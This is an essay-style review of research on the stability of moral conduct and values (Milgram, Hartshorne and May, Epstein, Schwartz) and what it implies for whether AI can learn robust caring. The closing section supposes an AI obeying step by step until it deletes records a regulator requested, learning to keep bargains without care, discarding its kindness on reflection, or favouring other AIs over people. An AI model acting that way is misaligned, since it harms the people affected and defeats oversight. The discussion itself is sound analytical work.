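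DeCelles's result seems to contradict Bendahan's, where honest leaders became more corrupt too. The two may be compatible, because DeCelles's participants made only one decision. Bendahan's honest leaders also behaved better at first, and their decline showed only over repeated decisions. People given power might act on their existing values at first, but those values might weaken over time.

Bendahan's experiments also deserve more weight because his leaders really could take other people's money, whereas DeCelles's participants only remembered having power and then had no more control over the pool than anyone else. Studies that merely prime a feeling of power have a poor replication record. One much-cited experiment found that people who recalled having power became worse at allowing for what someone else did or didn't know. The third Many Labs project, published in 2016, repeated it with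 more than 2,000 people and found practically no effect. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated a famous study of "power poses" with 200 people. Expansive poses made participants report feeling more powerful, but didn't change their hormones or make them take more financial risks. Neither replication tested selfishness, and DeCelles's finding could still be correct. But it depends on the same kind of prime, and on a difference in how two groups respond to it, which is harder to detect reliably than an average effect.

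### From a laboratory to real power

Leaders in an economic game control small sums of money for an hour or two, and they usually never have to face the people their decisions affect. A researcher sets the rules, watches them play and can stop the game. Even the Stanford guards had a superintendent above them. No experiment has given anyone power that lasts for years and that nobody else can take away, and it would be unethical to try. These experiments could underestimate the danger of such power, because they are too short for flattery and habit to change how leaders behave. They could also overestimate it, since people may treat a game as just a game, and a leader who has to live among his followers may come to care about them.

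Random assignment also has a drawback, because it shows how power affects people who didn't ask for it, while most people with great power wanted it and beat others to get it. Two of the leading abusers at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, had asked to work in the block where the abuse took place, and one had reportedly lost an earlier prison job over similar behavior. A historian who finds that powerful people are unusually ruthless therefore can't tell whether power made them that way.

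Close elections offer one way around this problem, because candidates who barely win and candidates who barely lose are probably much alike beforehand. *MPs for Sale?* (2009), by Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller, used such elections to compare the wealth that British parliamentary candidates left when they died. Conservatives who narrowly won a seat died almost twice as rich as those who narrowly lost, but winning made no clear difference for Labour candidates. Labour's winners had wanted office too, so ambition alone can't explain the Conservatives' gain. The difference between the parties might reflect their values, but it might equally mean that companies mostly offered directorships to Conservatives. A profitable directorship also doesn't show that an MP had stopped caring about the people who elected him.

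## How consistent moral conduct is over many occasions

In most of the experiments on obedience, helping and power, psychologists observed each person only once. A man who walked past someone in trouble may usually do so, or he may have been acting out of character. To tell which, psychologists have to observe the same people repeatedly. The largest attempt to do this for moral conduct is also one of the oldest.

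### Honesty and helpfulness among schoolchildren

Between 1928 and 1930, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published three volumes on the conduct of American schoolchildren. According to Croom's *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (2015), they gave 33 behavioral tests to 10,865 children, mostly aged 8 to 16, in 23 communities. The tests took place in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics.

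Many of the tests gave a child the chance to do wrong when nobody seemed to be watching. In one, the researchers collected the children's answers to a school test, secretly recorded them, and handed the papers back with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. Other tests let children peek during a party game or exaggerate their scores in an athletic contest. The researchers measured stealing by leaving a coin in a box of puzzles, and measured lying by asking children afterwards whether they had cheated. The tests of helpfulness included giving away things from a new pencil case and collecting pictures for children in hospital.

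Conduct on one test was a poor guide to conduct on another. Croom puts the average correlation between any two tests at about 0.20, and at 0.23 for the tests of altruism. Psychologists usually quote about 0.23 for the honesty tests too. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 57 per cent of the children in the more honest half on one test would also be in the more honest half on another, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

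Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn specific habits for specific situations rather than honesty in general. Conduct was much steadier when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key is a good example of a local trait. Ross and Nisbett point out that doing so on one test correlated at 0.79 with doing so on a similar test months later.

In 1963 Roger Burton reanalyzed the most reliable of the honesty tests and found a modest general factor, meaning a single underlying tendency that could account for between 35 and 43 per cent of the variation in all of them. This may be much the same result as a correlation of 0.23, even though the percentages look more favourable to character, because if six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23, a general factor will account for about 36 per cent of their variation.

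Hartshorne and May found a more encouraging correlation, 0.61, between children's total scores on five tests of helpfulness and their reputations for helpfulness. Teachers and classmates also agreed closely about which children were helpful, with a correlation of 0.81. Croom considers this a sign that the children behaved consistently. Consistent behavior may partly explain the agreement, but teachers and classmates see a child in the same few rooms and talk to one another, so they could agree even if the child behaved quite differently at home.

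Croom also objects that sceptics cannot draw conclusions about adults from children, whose characters Aristotle never expected to be fully formed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't give optimists any evidence about adults either.

### Mischel's ceiling

In his 1968 review, Mischel noticed that traits measured by questionnaire usually correlated between 0.20 and 0.30 with behavior measured in some other way, a figure he called the "personality coefficient". Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40. David Funder explains in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* that situationists came to treat these numbers as a ceiling on how well traits predict behavior and how well behavior in one situation predicts behavior in another.

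Funder replies that a correlation of 0.40 isn't small. If half of all trainees will succeed on an expensive course, he argues, an employer who selects people using a test with that correlation will be right about 70 per cent of the time. That figure applies when both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, split evenly. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and the employer only wants to predict who will finish in the top half, the figure is about 63 per cent. That is still useful to an employer who is hiring hundreds of people, but much less reassuring to someone who has to trust one person on one occasion.

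### Averaging many acts

In a 1979 reply to Mischel, Seymour Epstein argued that psychologists had relied too heavily on single acts, which are poor measures of a person's conduct just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student's ability. A child might cheat on one test because she slept badly, or stay honest on another because the teacher glanced up. Epstein showed that correlations rise steeply when researchers average many acts by the same person before comparing people.

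The reasoning behind this is fairly simple. Suppose that each act depends partly on the person and partly on everything else about the occasion. If single acts correlate with one another at r, the person's part makes up a share r of the variance, which is a measure of how spread out the results are, and everything else makes up the remaining 1 − r. When researchers average k acts, the person's part stays the same size, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The correlation between two such averages is the person's share of what is left, which gives a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910:

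r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and ten acts in each average, this is 2.3 divided by 3.07, or about 0.75. The same assumptions also give the correlation between an average and the person's next single act, which rises much more slowly:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with the next single act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
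| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.48 |

People differ reliably in how well they behave on average, so Harman was wrong if he meant that people act much alike whatever their character. But even a perfectly known average would correlate with a person's next act at only 0.48. A person from the more honest half of the population would land in the more honest half on the next occasion about two times in three. A nurse's good average is therefore helpful evidence of what she will do when she finds the drug cupboard unlocked, but it is far from a guarantee.

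Averaging also improves the case for studying unusually caring people, because researchers can identify them more reliably from several acts than from one. If acts correlate at 0.23 and researchers pick the most caring person in a thousand from one act, the average of that person's next ten acts is expected to be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. If they pick from ten acts, the figure is about 2.4.

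The formula assumes that acts in one average are as closely related to acts in the other as acts within the same average are to each other. This assumption fails if all ten acts in the first average come from school examinations and all ten in the second come from tax returns. Mischel and Philip Peake showed why this matters in a 1982 study of conscientiousness among students at Carleton College in Minnesota. They repeatedly observed behaviors such as attending class, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room. Averaging repeated observations made each behavior look much more stable over time, but the average correlation between different behaviors was still only about 0.13.

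Epstein could answer that researchers should also average across different behaviors. Even if the behaviors correlated with one another at only 0.13, two averages that each covered 19 different behaviors would correlate at about 0.74. But an average over so many kinds of situation only weakly predicts behavior in any one of them, and it is even less reliable for a situation unlike all of them. Nobody in these studies had great power over others or was told by a scientist to hurt someone, so averaging observations from classrooms and dormitories cannot show how people behave under those conditions.

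### Traits and situations on one scale

Mischel's critics also asked how large the effects of situations were. A correlation of 0.30 between a trait and behaviour accounts for 9 per cent of the variance. The other 91 per cent includes measurement error, chance and the effects of unmeasured traits as well as those of the situation, but some psychologists had assumed that it was all due to the situation.

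In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of some classic experiments into correlations. In the Good Samaritan study, hurry correlated with helping at −0.39. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, the correlation between the number of bystanders and helping was −0.38. In Milgram's experiments, obedience correlated at 0.42 with the victim's isolation and at 0.36 with the authority's closeness. None of these was much above the supposed ceiling for traits. A 2003 review by Richard and colleagues, cited by W. W. Norton, found that the average effect in social psychology was smaller still, at 0.21, with about two thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36.

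This is a strong reply to anyone who considers 0.40 trivial for a trait but impressive for a situation, though it doesn't show that traits and situations are equally powerful.

The size of a situational effect depends on which situations the researcher compares. Funder and Ozer compared versions of Milgram's experiment with one another, and an experimenter gave orders in all of them. When participants could hear the learner from the next room, 25 of 40 went to 450 volts under orders, but only 1 of 40 did so when participants chose the voltage themselves. That contrast gives a correlation of about 0.64. A starker contrast, such as between Milgram's laboratory and the same men's living rooms, would give a larger correlation. Researchers can't adjust traits in the same way, because they have to work with whatever range of honesty or kindness people have.

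A second difficulty is that the two kinds of correlation aren't shares of a single total, so both can be high. If a famine halves everyone's giving, the most generous person still gives the most. A high correlation for traits therefore doesn't rule out a situation that makes everyone behave worse.

The classic studies may also overstate the effects of situations, since they became classics partly because their results were so striking. Fischer and colleagues' average for the bystander effect, converted to the same scale, is only about −0.17, less than half the size of the effect in the seizure experiment. But it would be unfair to compare a trait measured over fifty occasions with a situation tested on one. If researchers watched each person fifty times in a hurry and fifty times at leisure, averaging would make the effect of hurry look larger too.

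Even a correlation of 0.40 is a large effect when something important depends on it. If two situations involve equal numbers of people, and half of all the people behave well, this correlation means that 70 per cent behave well in one situation and 30 per cent in the other. A hospital that could achieve such a change by giving its nurses ten more minutes per patient should do so, no matter how well the nurses' personalities also predicted their kindness.

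### Variation from hour to hour

William Fleeson suggested in 2001 that both sides had been right about different things. He asked students to report their behavior five times a day for two or three weeks, using scales for the five main personality traits. The typical student moved through nearly every level of every trait, so that a shy student was sometimes talkative and a careless one sometimes worked hard. Yet each student's average was almost perfectly stable from one part of the period to another.

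Fleeson therefore described a trait as a "density distribution", meaning the range of a person's behavior and how often each behavior occurs. Mischel's low correlations come from comparing single behaviors from these distributions, and Epstein's high ones from comparing the distributions' averages. If-then profiles would explain some of the variation within a distribution, because people respond to their situation.

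Fleeson's students rated their own behavior, so a student who wrongly thought he was considerate could produce a very stable average. Fleeson's scales also covered personality in general, not just moral conduct. Later researchers used similar methods to study everyday truthfulness. They again found that it varied both between people and from one situation to the next, and it depended partly on what people were trying to achieve.

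The robustness of a person's moral conduct may depend less on their average behavior than on their worst. Imagine that an observer rates two people's kindness from 0 to 10 on many occasions. Clara averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and Dev averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.75. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, Clara will fall below 3.5 about once in 44 occasions, and Dev only about once in 2,300. Averages alone would favor Clara both as a friend and as a prison guard. Someone choosing a friend might well prefer her, but someone choosing a guard should prefer Dev, because a guard can do more harm in one very bad hour than many kind hours can repair.

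### Cheating and giving measured more than once

The best recent evidence on actual moral conduct comes from Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*. They gave a demographically diverse sample of 1,916 adults and young people three chances to lie for a reward, up to three years apart. The tasks varied, as did the size of the reward and whether it was money or an escape from tedious work. Vice's *Study says people who cheat once are probably going to cheat again* describes one of the tasks. Participants wrote down a number between one and eight, saw a random number on a screen, and earned two euros if they said the two matched, which nobody could check.

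Since nobody could check who had cheated, the researchers had to infer consistency from the totals. Suppose that 1,000 people play and 300 say yes, as expected if 200 cheat and one in eight of the other 800 really has a match. They play again, and 300 say yes. If the same 200 people cheated both times, about 212 people should say yes twice. If cheating the first time were unrelated to cheating the second time, only about 90 should. Researchers can therefore estimate how consistent people are from the number who say yes twice, without identifying any liars. Isabel Thielmann's team used a more sophisticated statistical model and found strong consistency in most of its comparisons.

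This finding supports the idea of stable character much more than Hartshorne and May's results do, but the two are compatible. In Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann explains that earlier researchers compared very different situations, whereas her team chose situations with the same structure, in which participants always had a private chance to gain by giving a false answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman and Doris never disputed this sort of stability, only consistency across different kinds of situation. Still, a tendency that lasts for years and persists across different tasks and rewards is much broader than a tendency to pick up papers after finding a dime.

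It is less clear whether the honest participants cared about anyone. A false answer cost the researchers a couple of euros and hurt nobody in particular, so people may have told the truth out of principle, pride or habit. Thielmann's team also found that people who described themselves as honest and humble cheated less, but self-descriptions are not always so reliable. *How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024) compared what 63 people claimed to have achieved on three tasks with what they had actually achieved. Those who scored higher on a measure of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favorably, exaggerated more.

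Keller and Kiss (2024) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Thielmann's. They tested the same Hungarian primary school pupils in two different school years and looked for links between dishonesty and eight characteristics, including grades, disruptive behavior, patience, altruism and gender. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that dishonesty at this age is probably spontaneous and shaped by the situation. But the lack of links to these characteristics doesn't show that a pupil's earlier cheating fails to predict later cheating, since a pupil could cheat at every opportunity for reasons that none of the eight captured.

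Generosity, which is closer to caring than private honesty is, seems to be only moderately stable in the laboratory. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* reviews studies in which people played money-sharing games and then played again later. It gives correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and 0.36 over 124 days, and describes these as too low for judging individuals. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging four such games would raise 0.36 to about 0.69. The lower figure comes from a different study, so it doesn't prove that generosity becomes less stable over time, but it suggests that a single game can't identify a reliably generous person.

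None of these correlations would detect a general decline in conduct. In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, participants played a similar guessing game before and after a set of thinking exercises. They were much more dishonest the second time, whichever exercises they had done. They may have been bored, or they may have noticed that lying had no consequences, as an official whose accounts nobody reads could also notice over time.

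## Whether values persist when conduct lapses

The businessman in Milgram's first experiment who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" still gave every shock on the machine. Perhaps he didn't care about the man in the next room, or perhaps he cared and failed to act on it. We can't tell which from an experiment that records only conduct. The optimist's premise is about values, so it matters how often each description is right.

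### Three tests of having a value

One can decide whether someone has a value in at least three ways: by what the person endorses on reflection, by what they feel when acting against it, or by what they reliably do. These correspond roughly to the judgment, feeling and action that Kamtekar counted as parts of a virtue.

Kristjánsson (2008), in *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, imagines ten people at a bus stop when a distressed young girl asks for 80p to get home. Five of them give her money, but one of the five is a vain man who has waited for an audience. Another is in a bad mood and feels nothing for her, but gives on principle. Among those who refuse, one feels compassion but worries that people will think he is accosting her. The three tests disagree about several of these people, and also about the businessman:

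| | Endorses helping | Feels for the victim | Reliably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger who gives on principle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passenger afraid of how it looks | Probably | Yes | No |
| Passenger who never gives to anyone | No | No | No |
| Distressed but obedient participant | Probably | Probably | No |

The two "probablys" in the bottom row are warranted. The businessman would surely have agreed that it is wrong to torture people over a memory test, but many participants came to accept what they had done once Milgram had told them how important the research was. A person can endorse a value in general and also endorse his own violation of it. The businessman's distress could also have been partly about his own awkward position with a scientist watching. One session can't establish what he reliably did, only that he didn't help on one occasion when it mattered a great deal.

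If a value is something a person cares about and treats as a reason to act, the businessman probably had one. He asked to stop, presumably because the learner was in pain. How reliably he acts on that value then shows how robust it is, which is a separate question from whether he has it.

Philosophers call this sort of failure weakness of will, and they have long found it puzzling. The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* (2019) presents the puzzle as two claims that can't both be true. The first, an ordinary assumption, is that if a woman judges it better to do A than B, and believes she is free to do A, then she will try to do A if she tries to do either. The second is that weak-willed people make the same judgment and have the same belief, but try to do B.

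Some of Milgram's obedient participants were not weak-willed. Someone who thought the research justified the pain did not judge that it was better to stop, and someone who took the experimenter's "You have no other choice" literally may not have felt free to. The term "weak-willed" applies only to those who thought they should stop, knew they could, and carried on. Nobody knows how many of the obedient participants fit that description.

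Aristotle's term "soft" describes the participants more exactly. As Kristjánsson explains, Aristotle distinguished incontinent people, who give in to pleasure, from soft people, who have some grasp of what they should do but don't do it if it is at all painful. The participants gave the shocks to avoid the unpleasantness of defying the experimenter, and none of them enjoyed giving them.

### How psychologists measure values

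Psychologists have also studied values directly, usually with questionnaires based on the work of the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and guide people's lives. Schwartz's theory has ten of them, arranged in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. They fall into four groups:

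- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence, which is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature.
- **Self-enhancement:** power and achievement, on the opposite side of the circle.
- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition.
- **Openness to change:** self-direction and stimulation, opposite conservation. The tenth value, hedonism, lies between this group and self-enhancement.

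In one common type of values questionnaire, people read short descriptions of someone, such as a person who thinks it is important to help those around them, and rate how much that person is like them. Most people rate nearly every value as at least somewhat important, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, or ask people to choose between values.

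The resulting score measures priorities, which isn't quite the same as how much someone cares. Suppose a woman rates benevolence at 5 and her average rating across all the values is 4, so her benevolence score is +1. A war begins, she worries much more about security, and her average rises to 4.5. Her benevolence score drops to +0.5, although she still rates benevolence at 5. Whether she has become less caring depends on whether safety and kindness compete in her life, as they often do in a war.

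### How stable adults' values are

Over a few years, adults mostly keep their positions relative to one another in how strongly they hold each value. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people three times at four-year intervals, beginning when they were between 20 and 28. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.77 means that about 78 per cent of the people in the top half on a value would still be there four years later.

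Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found less stability in a much larger sample. They surveyed 2,875 Australian adults, with an average age of about 54, twice over two years. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.55 for 20 narrower values, compared with 0.75 for personality traits. It was 0.51 for caring for people close to you, which implies that about a third of the people in the top half on that value in the first survey would have been in the bottom half in the second.

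Caring values are probably more stable than the observed correlation of 0.51 suggests, because Joshua Lake's team measured each value with a single item, and single items are noisy. If the item's reliability were 0.7, for example, the correlation between people's underlying priorities would be about 0.73, close to the figures for the younger sample.

Lake and colleagues also found that a value was generally much more stable among people who considered it important. For the desire for wealth, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Benevolence was one of the exceptions. For caring for people close to you, the correlation was 0.50 at both points. They suggest that nearly everybody is under pressure to be benevolent, so its stability depends less on how much it matters to the individual. Another possible explanation is that benevolence was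 among the most important values in the sample as a whole, and when most people score near the top, it is hard to measure how much they differ.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses two long-running German surveys, one of peace activists and one of the general population. The surveys indicate that average values keep changing throughout adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* followed American adults over three years. Their unmitigated self-interest and materialism declined on average, while the rank-order stability of their values was nearly as high as that of personality traits. Ordinary aging, at least, doesn't seem to make people care less about others.

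### What changes them

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, or simply at two times. These are their average effect sizes, leaving out combinations for which they reported no result:

| | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of time | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
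| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| War or terrorism | | 0.94 | | |
| Deliberate intervention | 0.51 | | 0.50 | |

The figures in the table probably mostly record how far values moved in either direction, although Doris Pop and Oana David describe some of them as increases. Every figure is positive, so if they were all increases, education would make people care more about others, status, tradition and novelty all at once. That would conflict with four studies described in *The Structure of Value Change*, in which opposing values tended to move in opposite directions. If the figures do record the size of changes regardless of direction, random fluctuation would also produce positive numbers. The row for the passage of time is a reason for caution, because values moved about as much when nothing in particular happened as they did during education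 or after emigration.

War still stands out, but the figure comes from only three samples, and there is no corresponding figure for self-transcendence. Individual studies fill some of the gap. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis began to give more importance to security, tradition and power, and less to benevolence and universalism, according to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*. *Does Deployment to War Affect Public Service Motivation?* found that soldiers from two companies that served in Afghanistan in 2011 became less compassionate but more committed to the public interest, while their willingness to sacrifice themselves did not change systematically. Perhaps their concern moved from individuals to a cause, which is roughly what Haslam and Reicher think happened to Milgram's participants within an hour.

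Some shifts in values are brief. Finnish adolescents cared more about security just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but soon returned to normal. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* summarizes work by Bojanowska and colleagues, who found that Polish adults put more weight on benevolence two weeks into the first lockdown, but the increase was already fading after four. So a threat can increase or decrease people's concern for others. The direction may depend on whether the threat comes from other people or from a virus that everyone faces together, though two studies can hardly establish that.

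New jobs seem to change values less than one might expect. In a 2014 paper, Anat Bardi and colleagues studied police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. All three groups' values suited their new surroundings from early on, which suggests that people choose settings that fit them. Clear signs of further adjustment appeared mainly among the migrants, whose circumstances had changed the most.

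Deliberate persuasion can also change values. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv, also in 2014, used a short exercise in which people convinced themselves that helping others was important. Participants then rated benevolence as more important to them, and still did four weeks later. But propaganda might similarly weaken people's concern for others.

### How well stated values predict conduct

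Stable questionnaire answers would be of little interest if people's stated values were unconnected to their conduct. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the strength of the connection varies by value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviors that express them, universalism moderately, and benevolence only marginally.

Bardi and Schwartz attribute at least part of the difference to social norms. Almost everyone is under pressure to be kind to friends and colleagues, so people who don't value benevolence much often behave as if they did. In an office where everyone is expected to visit a colleague in hospital, 90 of 100 employees who value benevolence highly might go, and 80 of 100 who don't. The correlation between value and conduct would be only 0.14. If employees with the same values worked in an office with no such expectation, 70 of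 the first group might go and 30 of the second, and the correlation would be 0.40.

So the weak result for benevolence is compatible with caring values mattering a lot when nobody is watching. But it also means much everyday kindness comes from norms, as critics of Turner and Pope suspected. In this example, 70 fewer people visit their colleague when nobody expects them to.

Values also compete with one another. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) studied how the balance between values predicts behavior by asking 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States about their values, their own behavior and a partner's behavior. Milgram's participants faced a similar tradeoff between concern for the learner and conformity. Social pressure can lead people to act with more or less care for others than they feel, whether by visiting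 a hospital or by pressing the switch in Milgram's experiment.

### Whether only the conduct varies

A defender of the optimist's premise could say that people's values are stable and only their conduct varies. This view fits the distress of Milgram's participants, the trembling hands of the women who failed to report a seizure, and the fall in obedience when the experimenter left the room.

The surveys support the defense less than they seem to. Someone who fills in the same questionnaire at home in 2015 and 2019 is in much the same situation both times, so the results show stability over time but are weak evidence of stability across situations. They may also reflect a stable self-image. A man who has always thought of himself as kind will probably keep ticking the same boxes, however he behaves. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal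 Values*, other people's reports of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own. This makes it less likely that the stability is purely self-flattery, but acquaintances can have fixed impressions too, and they mostly see the person in familiar settings.

The wartime studies come closest to surveying people under pressure, and those people's values changed. The defense that values persist when conduct lapses is therefore partly false as well as hard to prove.

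Even where values do persist when conduct lapses, this may not comfort anyone else. Suppose an office manager forbids employees to visit a colleague in hospital, and 15 of the 100 who care about him go anyway, compared with 5 of the others. Their values still make a difference, but the colleague can't tell the 85 who care and stayed away from the people who never cared.

### Whether weakness is easier to repair

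The best reply is that weakness of will can be remedied in ways that indifference cannot. A nurse who is too frightened to contradict a surgeon, and lies awake afterwards, already wants to behave differently. Her hospital can help by letting any staff member stop an operation without giving a reason. The same rule would not help a nurse who didn't care what happened to the patient.

Some evidence suggests that planning ahead helps people act on their goals. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of plans that specify what a person will do when a particular situation arises, and found an average effect size of 0.65. A 2005 study they published with Thomas Webb suggested that such plans mainly help people who are already committed to the goal. Most of this research concerns goals such as studying and exercise, so it is a guess that a plan like "if he asks to be let out,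 I will stand up" would have helped Milgram's participants.

Repair also depends on the person still seeing the lapse as a lapse. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. If so, repeatedly failing to act on it may let it fade. Kristjánsson describes weak-willed people as progressing towards character "if all is well", but that condition isn't always met. A manager who feels terrible the first time she refuses a sick employee's request for leave could make a rule against doing it again. If she keeps refusing such requests, she may instead decide that employees exaggerate and no longer see her refusals as lapses.

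## What the evidence means for the argument from humans to AI

Several of the studies that made caring values look fragile have turned out to be weak. The Stanford researchers coached their guards, the dime study did not replicate, and some of Milgram's participants doubted that anyone was getting shocks. These flaws weaken the evidence that caring values are fragile, but they don't show that those values are robust.

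### What remains when a study fails

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that caring values are as likely to be fragile as robust, so her odds of fragility to robustness are 1:1. She then learns of an experiment whose result is four times as likely if caring values are fragile as if they are robust. Her odds become 4:1, or an 80 per cent chance of fragility. If she later finds out that the researchers made up the data, she should return to 1:1. She shouldn't count the fraud as evidence for robustness, because dishonest researchers could have made up the same data whatever people are like.

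The mistake is easy to make because going from 80 per cent to 50 feels like good news about human nature. Someone who learned about the Stanford prison experiment at school, and twenty years later learned that the guards had been coached, may have reason to think better of people than she did the day before, but not better than she did before she had heard of the experiment.

The number of other studies that hold up also matters. Three independent studies that each favored fragility 4:1 would together make the odds 64:1. If one proved worthless and a reanalysis cut another to 2:1, the odds would still be 8:1. An optimist who discusses only the dime and prison studies discounts the weakest evidence and ignores the strongest, which comes from the obedience studies. Sceptics can overstate the case for fragility by multiplying the odds from studies that aren't independent. If journals in the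 1970s preferred surprising results, 64:1 was too high even before any study was discredited.

A failed replication can provide new evidence as well as cast doubt on the original study. The large replication of the Ten Commandments study is good evidence that a brief moral reminder makes little difference to cheating. It isn't evidence that people are honest, because the reminder would also have made little difference if people cheated consistently.

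Debunking the evidence that caring is fragile does not provide positive evidence that it is robust. That has to come from people who could easily have done nothing but helped anyway. In the street footage, for example, at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts. How far this should move the odds depends on how often people would have intervened if caring were fragile. They may have done so fairly often, because many interveners were probably friends of the people fighting, and there were usually plenty of people present. If the footage is only twice as likely if caring is robust as if it is fragile, it moves the odds modestly, from even to 2:1 in favor of robust caring.

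### Which findings bear on which claim

The best-supported claim is that some people's caring values last. Fourteen of the 40 men in Milgram's first experiment refused to finish, at least some of them because they believed the learner was suffering. Several guards in the Stanford prison experiment stayed mild while the researchers pressed guards to be harsh. Thielmann's team also found honesty that lasted, though it didn't necessarily come from caring about anyone.

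Most of the experiments observed each person only once, which weakens this evidence because luck can make people look robust. If 1,000 people each took three very different tests, and 35 per cent did well on each (the share who defied Milgram's experimenter), about 43 would do well on all three even if the results were unrelated. A researcher who interviewed those 43 to find out where their caring came from would be studying people who had done well by chance. But if results on the tests correlated at 0.23, as they did in Hartshorne and May's honesty tests, the number would be roughly 100 under a simple model. Most of that group would have done well because of something about them, and their histories would be worth knowing.

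The claim that most people keep caring values in ordinary life looks true of their concern for people they know. Only 3 of 20 participants obeyed Milgram's experimenter to the end when the learner was a friend or relative, and bystanders who seemed to know someone in a fight were far more likely to step in. Adults also mostly keep their rank relative to other people on caring values for years. Concern for strangers is less dependable because it weakens when other people might help and can depend on which football shirt the victim is wearing. Even so, all 18 people who had agreed to watch a stranger's belongings chased the thief. The failed studies of warmth, cleanliness and coins don't support the claim, but they do remove a reason to think that everyday kindness is just a product of mood.

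It is less clear how much of this everyday decency comes from caring, since people's stated benevolence only weakly predicted their kind behavior.

The evidence suggests that most people don't reliably act on their values under pressure. Obedience is the best-replicated finding in this literature, and in several versions of Milgram's experiment most participants gave every shock. Doubts about whether participants believed the shocks were real weaken this evidence but don't eliminate it. The evidence about the effects of power is much weaker. Without the Stanford experiment, it comes mostly from short economic games played for small sums, in which even honest leaders became more corrupt over time.

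In Milgram's experiment, an authority people had reason to trust asked them to do something slightly worse each time, and no single step was obviously the place to stop. An AI system may face the same conditions, because developers train these systems to follow instructions, and a long task can consist of many small requests. A company might ask its system to tidy a file of customer complaints, then merge the duplicates, then shorten the angry ones, and finally delete those a regulator has asked to see. A system that had acquired an ordinary person's concern for others and deference to authority might well object and still carry on to the end, as Milgram's businessman did.

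### Why critics doubt that the human example carries over

Even if most people had passed every test, that would not show that an AI could learn to care in the same way. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks human kindness depends on many specific details of how humans are. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have brought many of the same benefits. An AI trained to get on with people could therefore learn to keep its bargains without caring about anyone.

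Soares also suspects that empathy depends on how the brain is built. People may use the same mental machinery to imagine another person's pain as they use to feel their own, so that imagining it hurts. If an AI represented people quite differently from how it represented itself, the same training might produce no empathy. Soares offers this as an example of how much could depend on the design of a mind, and does not claim to know that empathy works this way.

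Situationist research gives Soares some support. Human concern has limits that few people would have predicted. For example, it fades when a bystander looks calm. A mind with a different design might have equally odd limits in different places, and its designers wouldn't know where to look for them. Soares makes this point about power. We know that power corrupts people, so we can try to guard against it, but an AI might have a similar weakness triggered by circumstances that wouldn't tempt a human.

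Turner and Pope reply that engineers can study the human learning process without repeating evolution. This reply is less effective against Soares's point about design, because human learning may depend on inborn rewards and on features of the brain that nobody has yet identified.

Soares's most interesting objection is that an AI might reflect on its kindness and decide to drop it. Suppose an AI is kind to people it can see through its camera but indifferent to everyone else. Most people are somewhat like this, as Singer's drowning child thought experiment illustrates. A person who notices the inconsistency may decide to care more about distant children, but the AI might decide that its kindness to the people it can see was the error. People sometimes do this too, as when a manager gets used to refusing sick employees' requests and stops seeing her refusals as lapses.

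Other critics think people treat each other well mainly because they are roughly equal in power. People treat animals, which can't retaliate, much worse than they treat their neighbors. Someone who had been able to destroy any opponent since childhood might never have learned to value cooperation. An AI might also deal mostly with other AI systems and learn to care about them instead of people.

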